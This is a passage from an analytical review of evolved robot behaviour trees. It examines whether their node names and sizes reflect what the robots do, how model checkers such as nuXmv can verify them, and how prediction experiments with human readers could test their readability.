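Montague and colleagues support their claim of readability with one high-scoring arbitrator, which they pruned by hand and described in words. This tree fits their description:

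```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: carrying food
│   ├─ evolved tree: go away from food
│   └─ condition: in nest
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: carrying food
│   └─ evolved tree: go to food
└─ evolved tree: reduce density
```

A robot without food fails both "carrying food" tests and runs "reduce density". A robot with food runs "go away from food". If it has still not reached the nest, it then runs "go to food", which seems to take it back to where it came from.

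Montague and colleagues acknowledge that this looks nonsensical. If both trees did what their names suggest and moved the robot equally far, the robot would go back and forth without delivering anything. They suggest that the arbitrator uses "go to food" to move the robot forwards or backwards, which is often all that going to food involves.

In the arena, food surrounds the nest, so a robot that starts near the centre and drives straight in almost any direction will soon reach food. A tree could therefore score well at going to food without testing where the food is.

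The layout also suggests what the other two trees are for. Because food surrounds the nest, robots crowded there move towards food when they spread out, so "reduce density" may be how they find it. Moving away from the food takes them towards the nest, so "go away from food" may be how they bring it home. Montague and colleagues do not discuss this, and it would need testing.

An evolved tree is named for the behaviour that the search rewarded over 20 seconds in one arena. The arbitrator may run the same tree for only a few ticks, in situations that were rare while the tree was evolving. The name is even less informative when eight trees share it, because the team chose those eight for their differences. One version of "go to food" might mostly reverse while another mostly turns clockwise.

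Named actions hide detail in hand-written controllers too, but there the person who chose the name usually also wrote the rule behind it. Here the rule evolved, so an analyst would have to read the lower tree, or watch it run on its own, before relying on its name.

Two simple experiments, which the paper does not report, would test the suggestion about "go to food". The first would replace that tree with a plain forward or backward movement and measure foraging again. If the score stayed the same, the robot would not need anything more specific from the tree. The second would put all the food on one side of the arena and run "go to food" alone. A tree that only drives straight would miss the food from most starting directions.

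### Blocks with a stated purpose

Neupane and Goodrich (2022), in *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees*, used a grammar, which is a set of rules for which nodes can go where. Their rules build trees from blocks that contain a postcondition, preconditions and an action. The postcondition describes the state that the block should bring about, and the preconditions must hold before the action can run. This block picks up an object:

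```
selector
├─ condition: already carrying the object
└─ sequence
    ├─ condition: the object can be carried
    └─ action: pick up the object
```

The robot picks up the object only if it can carry it and is not already doing so.

This format should help a reader because the block's purpose appears as a condition that software can test, whereas in the Napier controller it appears only in a name. However, the grammar fixes only the position of the postcondition. In this hand-written block, picking up the object makes the postcondition true, but in an evolved block the search chooses the postcondition and the action separately, so the two may be unrelated.

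The printed grammar also allows a dummy postcondition that always succeeds. In a block with this postcondition, the selector never reaches the action. The score might favour these blocks, because it adds a point whenever a postcondition succeeds, but it also rewards visiting new places, which would favour trees that move the robot. Neupane and Goodrich do not report how many of their evolved blocks had a dummy postcondition.

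### Readable trees that cannot forage

The swarm had 100 simulated agents on a 100 × 100 grid. In one task they carried food to a central hub from a site 30 units away, and in the other they cleared debris from around the hub. Each agent evolved its own tree as it worked, using copies of trees from agents it met. A run counted as a success if the swarm moved more than 80% of the food or debris within 12,000 steps.

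The new method succeeded in 75% of 64 runs, compared with 9.3% for the team's previous method, which used a less restrictive grammar and a score designed for each task. The new method replaced the task-specific part of the score with feedback from the trees' own conditions.

Across 100 evolution experiments, the team collected 3,235 different trees. Of these, 97.8% had a single block and 2% had two. Foraging requires at least four blocks (one each to find the food, pick it up, return to the hub and drop the food there), so almost none of these trees could forage alone.

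The swarm succeeded because its agents kept changing trees. An agent might run a tree that picks up food, then evolve one that takes it back to the hub. When Neupane and Goodrich stopped evolution and gave all 100 agents the fittest tree, the swarm failed at both tasks. With a mixture of the best trees, it delivered less than 1% of the food. Combining several of the best trees under a parallel node helped, but they still considered the performance unsatisfactory.

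To understand how the swarm forages, an analyst needs to know which tree each agent ran at each moment and what made it switch trees. Even a complete understanding of one of these trees would not provide that information. An analyst would probably learn more about the swarm from a log of these switches than from further study of any one tree.

The previous method produced trees with all four parts more often. Fixed mixtures of its trees often succeeded, especially at clearing debris, but few of its searches produced a successful swarm. In these experiments, the newer method evolved successful swarms more often, but the explanation of their behaviour was spread across many small trees.

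Neither version of the method comes with evidence that other people understood its trees. In *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees* (2019), Neupane and Goodrich explained one tree from the earlier version by dividing it into four phases: carrying food, dropping food, exploring, and travelling from the hub to a site. They thought an expert could read and improve the tree, but called this a subjective observation that they would quantify in future work. The 2022 paper does not report a test of this.

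Even their labels can mislead. According to their fuller description, the agent drops its food when there are "some objects near it", which need not include the hub. Someone who read only the label "food drop phase" would probably assume that the agent waits until it reaches the hub.

### What node counts measure

Size is the easiest property of a tree to measure, and it clearly matters when a tree is very large. *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Iovino, Styrud and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that learned to play the video game StarCraft from expert demonstrations. The method turned each demonstration into a sequence and put all the sequences under one selector. Even after simplification, the trees had more than 50,000 nodes. Iovino and colleagues call them hard to read, and no analyst could realistically follow one node by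 node.

When trees are small enough to read, node count is a poor guide to whether people understand them. The Napier arbitrator is short, but its leaf names may be misleading. Most of the trees in the 2022 grammar study have only one block, but the swarm's success depends on how agents switch between them. Scheper and colleagues left out a condition when they described the DelFly's tree, even though it had only eight nodes.

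The node count also depends on how the tree is presented. In the frisbee tree, for example, a five-node collision subtree counted as one node. Measures such as node count and depth describe the tree itself, so they cannot establish whether a person can use it to predict the robot's behaviour.

### Translating the DelFly's tree for a model checker

A model checker is a program that tests a statement against every case a mathematical model allows. The 2026 paper on *BehaVerify* describes a tool that prepares behaviour trees for a model checker called nuXmv. The user specifies the tree, the rules for how the world changes between ticks, and the property to check. The tool translates these into a model, and nuXmv either confirms the property or returns a counterexample.

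The DelFly's eight-node tree is small enough to translate by hand. The illustrative translation here follows the tool's method, but neither team produced it.

A direct translation would treat each visit to a node as a separate step. *BehaVerify* instead compresses a whole tick into one step by giving a variable a new version after each node that might change it. For the DelFly, let *d* be the total disparity, *w* the window response and *r* the rudder setting:

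*r*₁ = 0.2

*r*₂ = 1 if *d* ≥ 132, otherwise *r*₁

*r*₃ = −0.4 if *d* ≥ 132 and *w* < 69, otherwise *r*₂

The flight software reads *r*₃ at the end of the tick. All that matters about each sensor value is whether it passes its threshold, so there are four cases to check.

| Near a wall (*d* ≥ 132) | Window detected (*w* < 69) | Final rudder setting |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
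| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | −0.4 |

Scheper and colleagues describe the drone as turning moderately left when it detects a window. Written as a formal property, this is "if *w* < 69, then *r*₃ = −0.4". The property is false in the second row, where the drone detects a window but keeps turning slightly right. A model checker would return this row as a counterexample, which the team could have used to correct the description.

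The reverse property is true. If *r*₃ = −0.4, then the drone is near a wall and has detected a window. Only the last row produces a setting of −0.4, and both conditions hold there. This proves the property because the four rows cover every possible combination of sensor readings.

Some properties concern what happens over many ticks. *BehaVerify* gives the example of a drone on a 20 × 20 grid. The drone's five-node tree requests a new goal when the drone reaches the current one, and otherwise moves it one square north, south, east or west. The model allows any of the four directions at each tick.

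The drone is not guaranteed to reach its goal, because it could move north and south forever. However, nuXmv confirms a weaker statement, that some sequence of moves leads to the goal from every square. An analyst who wrote that the drone "can always reach its goal" would need to make clear whether they meant that it will get there or only that it could.

### How large a tree the checker can handle

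Compressing each tick makes a big difference for larger trees. The 2026 paper compares the two translations on trees of increasing size. These are the times to check one property, with a limit of five minutes:

| Nodes in the tree | One step per node visit | One step per tick |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 4.6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 263 | 53 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 519 | over 5 minutes | 0.24 seconds |
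| 2,055 | over 5 minutes | 2.2 seconds |

A second type of property took longer, about 154 seconds for the largest tree. The compressed model does not need to track which node is running, so its number of possible states depends on the variables, not the number of nodes. The test trees had only a counter and one true-or-false variable. An evolved tree with 134 nodes, like the frisbee swarm's, would be small by this measure. But its registers hold continuous directions and distances, which an analyst would have to round to a limited set of values to use the tool's standard method. Finer rounding would make the model more accurate but much larger.

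A model checker can also work with leaves that nobody can read. In another example, a neural network chooses the drone's moves on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. Its inputs are the coordinates of the drone and the goal. The tool ran the network on all 10,000 possible combinations and gave nuXmv a table of the results.

The team checked two networks this way. Using nuXmv, they proved that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle, and that the first, which had made no errors on its training data, would always bring the drone to any goal that was not inside an obstacle. The second had been wrong on about one training example in 2,000, and they found a case where it left the drone stuck forever, which its accuracy of 99.95% would not have shown.

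The same approach could help with the Napier controller. A translation of "go to food" would contain the nodes of the evolved tree, so a misleading name would not affect the result. The analyst would still have to model how nine robots move and exchange messages, which would be much harder than modelling one drone on a grid.

### What a proof assumes

A proof about a tree is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. *BehaVerify* assumes that every node returns immediately and that the environment does not change during a tick. A real sensor might update during a tick, so two tests of the same register could give different results. The DelFly's software avoided this by filling the registers before each tick.

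The user also decides which sensor readings are possible. The DelFly proof allows any combination of disparity and window response, so it holds in any room. The counterexample may not occur in practice, since the window response might never fall below 69 when the drone is far from every wall. To prove that the drone will eventually fly through the window, an analyst would need a model of the room, the cameras, the rudder's delay and the drafts.

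The kilobot study shows how a wrong assumption could lead to a misleading proof. Jones and colleagues argued that a kilobot is too slow to pass the nest test. If an analyst modelled this as a rule that the nest distance never falls by more than 4 mm per update, the model checker would prove that the final left turn never runs. A model that included lost messages could produce a counterexample, because the register can jump when a robot regains contact with a neighbour.

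The tool also assumes that inner nodes follow the rules of the Python library PyTrees, which has no direct equivalent of the sequence with memory in BehaviorTree.CPP. The team therefore could not exactly recreate a drone controller written for BehaviorTree.CPP, and checked the closest version they could build.

In that version, they found that the drone could fail to land when its battery became critical. A low battery first sends the drone into a navigation branch, which returns "running". If the battery then becomes critical, a node with memory resumes the navigation branch and skips the battery tests. The earlier work on this controller had not checked for this problem. The team attributes the flaw to the tree itself, but the tool from the earlier work has not confirmed the result because it timed out on an even simpler property.

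A model checker tests only the properties someone writes down. An engineer who designs a tree usually knows what each branch is for and can turn that purpose into a property. With an evolved tree, the analyst has to work out what a branch is for before the checker can test that reading.

*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* describes a program that automatically translates a tree into a formal language called Fiacre. An engineer can check the translated model in advance, then run it on the robot in place of the usual behaviour-tree software, so the same node rules apply in the check and on the robot. The software that runs the model can also monitor properties while the robot operates, which may catch situations that the model of the world left out.

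The papers on the DelFly, kilobot, frisbee and building-search trees do not report using a model checker. Checking the published descriptions of the smallest trees against their nodes would take little extra work.

### Asking other people to predict the robot

The most direct test of a tree's readability is to show it to people who did not create it and ask them what the robot will do. A brief literature search found no study that did this with evolved trees, though one may exist. The available evidence is mostly about trees that people designed, and it measures other things.

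*Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), a study of robotics applications, calls the structure of behaviour trees "purportedly easy-to-understand". *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, a manuscript still under review in September 2026, provides some evidence from practitioners. The researchers spent three months introducing behaviour trees to a team at a car company, then surveyed 34 people who work with robots. Participants said the trees made a robot's decisions clearer and helped them communicate with colleagues, including non-technical ones. The survey recorded people's opinions of how well they understood the trees, and the study did not test whether they could predict a robot's behaviour. Most respondents also did not generate their trees with planning software.

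*User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017) comes closer, because its participants had to get a robot to do something. In this preliminary study, novices successfully wrote robot programs using behaviour trees, but their main difficulty was understanding what the robot would do and why. They did relatively poorly in one of the four test conditions, which the authors attribute to mistaken ideas about what the robot could do, but better in another that used more complex operations. This is further evidence that complexity and understanding need separate measures. However, the novices were writing their own programs, not reading a tree that evolution produced.

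Recent work on automatically built trees has concentrated on questions other than readability. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of how behaviour trees can help robots adapt. Some methods generate a tree from a plan, a demonstration or an instruction in ordinary language. Others evolve a tree from a simple starting point or repair an existing one, sometimes while the robot is running. The team asked researchers and practitioners whether these methods meet robots' needs, but the answers do not show whether people can read the resulting trees. If a tree changes while the robot is running, even a reader who understood the original would have to read it again.

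A prediction test would be fairly easy to run with the DelFly's tree. Each question would give the four sensor register readings and ask whether the drone will turn slightly right, hard right or moderately left. Someone guessing at random would average four right out of 12, and would get eight or more only about 2% of the time. The most informative questions would describe a visible window with no wall nearby, because the published description gives the wrong answer there.

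These questions test only whether a reader can follow the rules for one tick, which a patient reader could do by hand. The test should also ask about whole journeys, for example by asking readers to pick the robot's actual path from several recordings. A reader who can follow the rules can still mispredict the path. Jones and colleagues had a correct equation for the frisbee tree but wrongly expected a single robot to keep pushing towards the target.

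The experimenters could give one group the full evolved tree, a second group the pruned tree, and a third group the pruned tree with a written explanation. Comparing the first two groups would show how much pruning helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether the explanation adds anything. A fourth group could receive an evolved neural network that does the same task, along with graphs of its responses. That would test the claim that trees are easier to understand than networks, which most of the evolved-tree studies assume.

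The Napier controller would suit a different comparison. One group would see the arbitrator with its original names, and another would see the same tree with each name replaced by a neutral label, such as "tree A" for "go to food". Both groups could open each evolved tree and look at its nodes. If the original names are misleading, the first group might answer faster but make more mistakes about where the robot goes.
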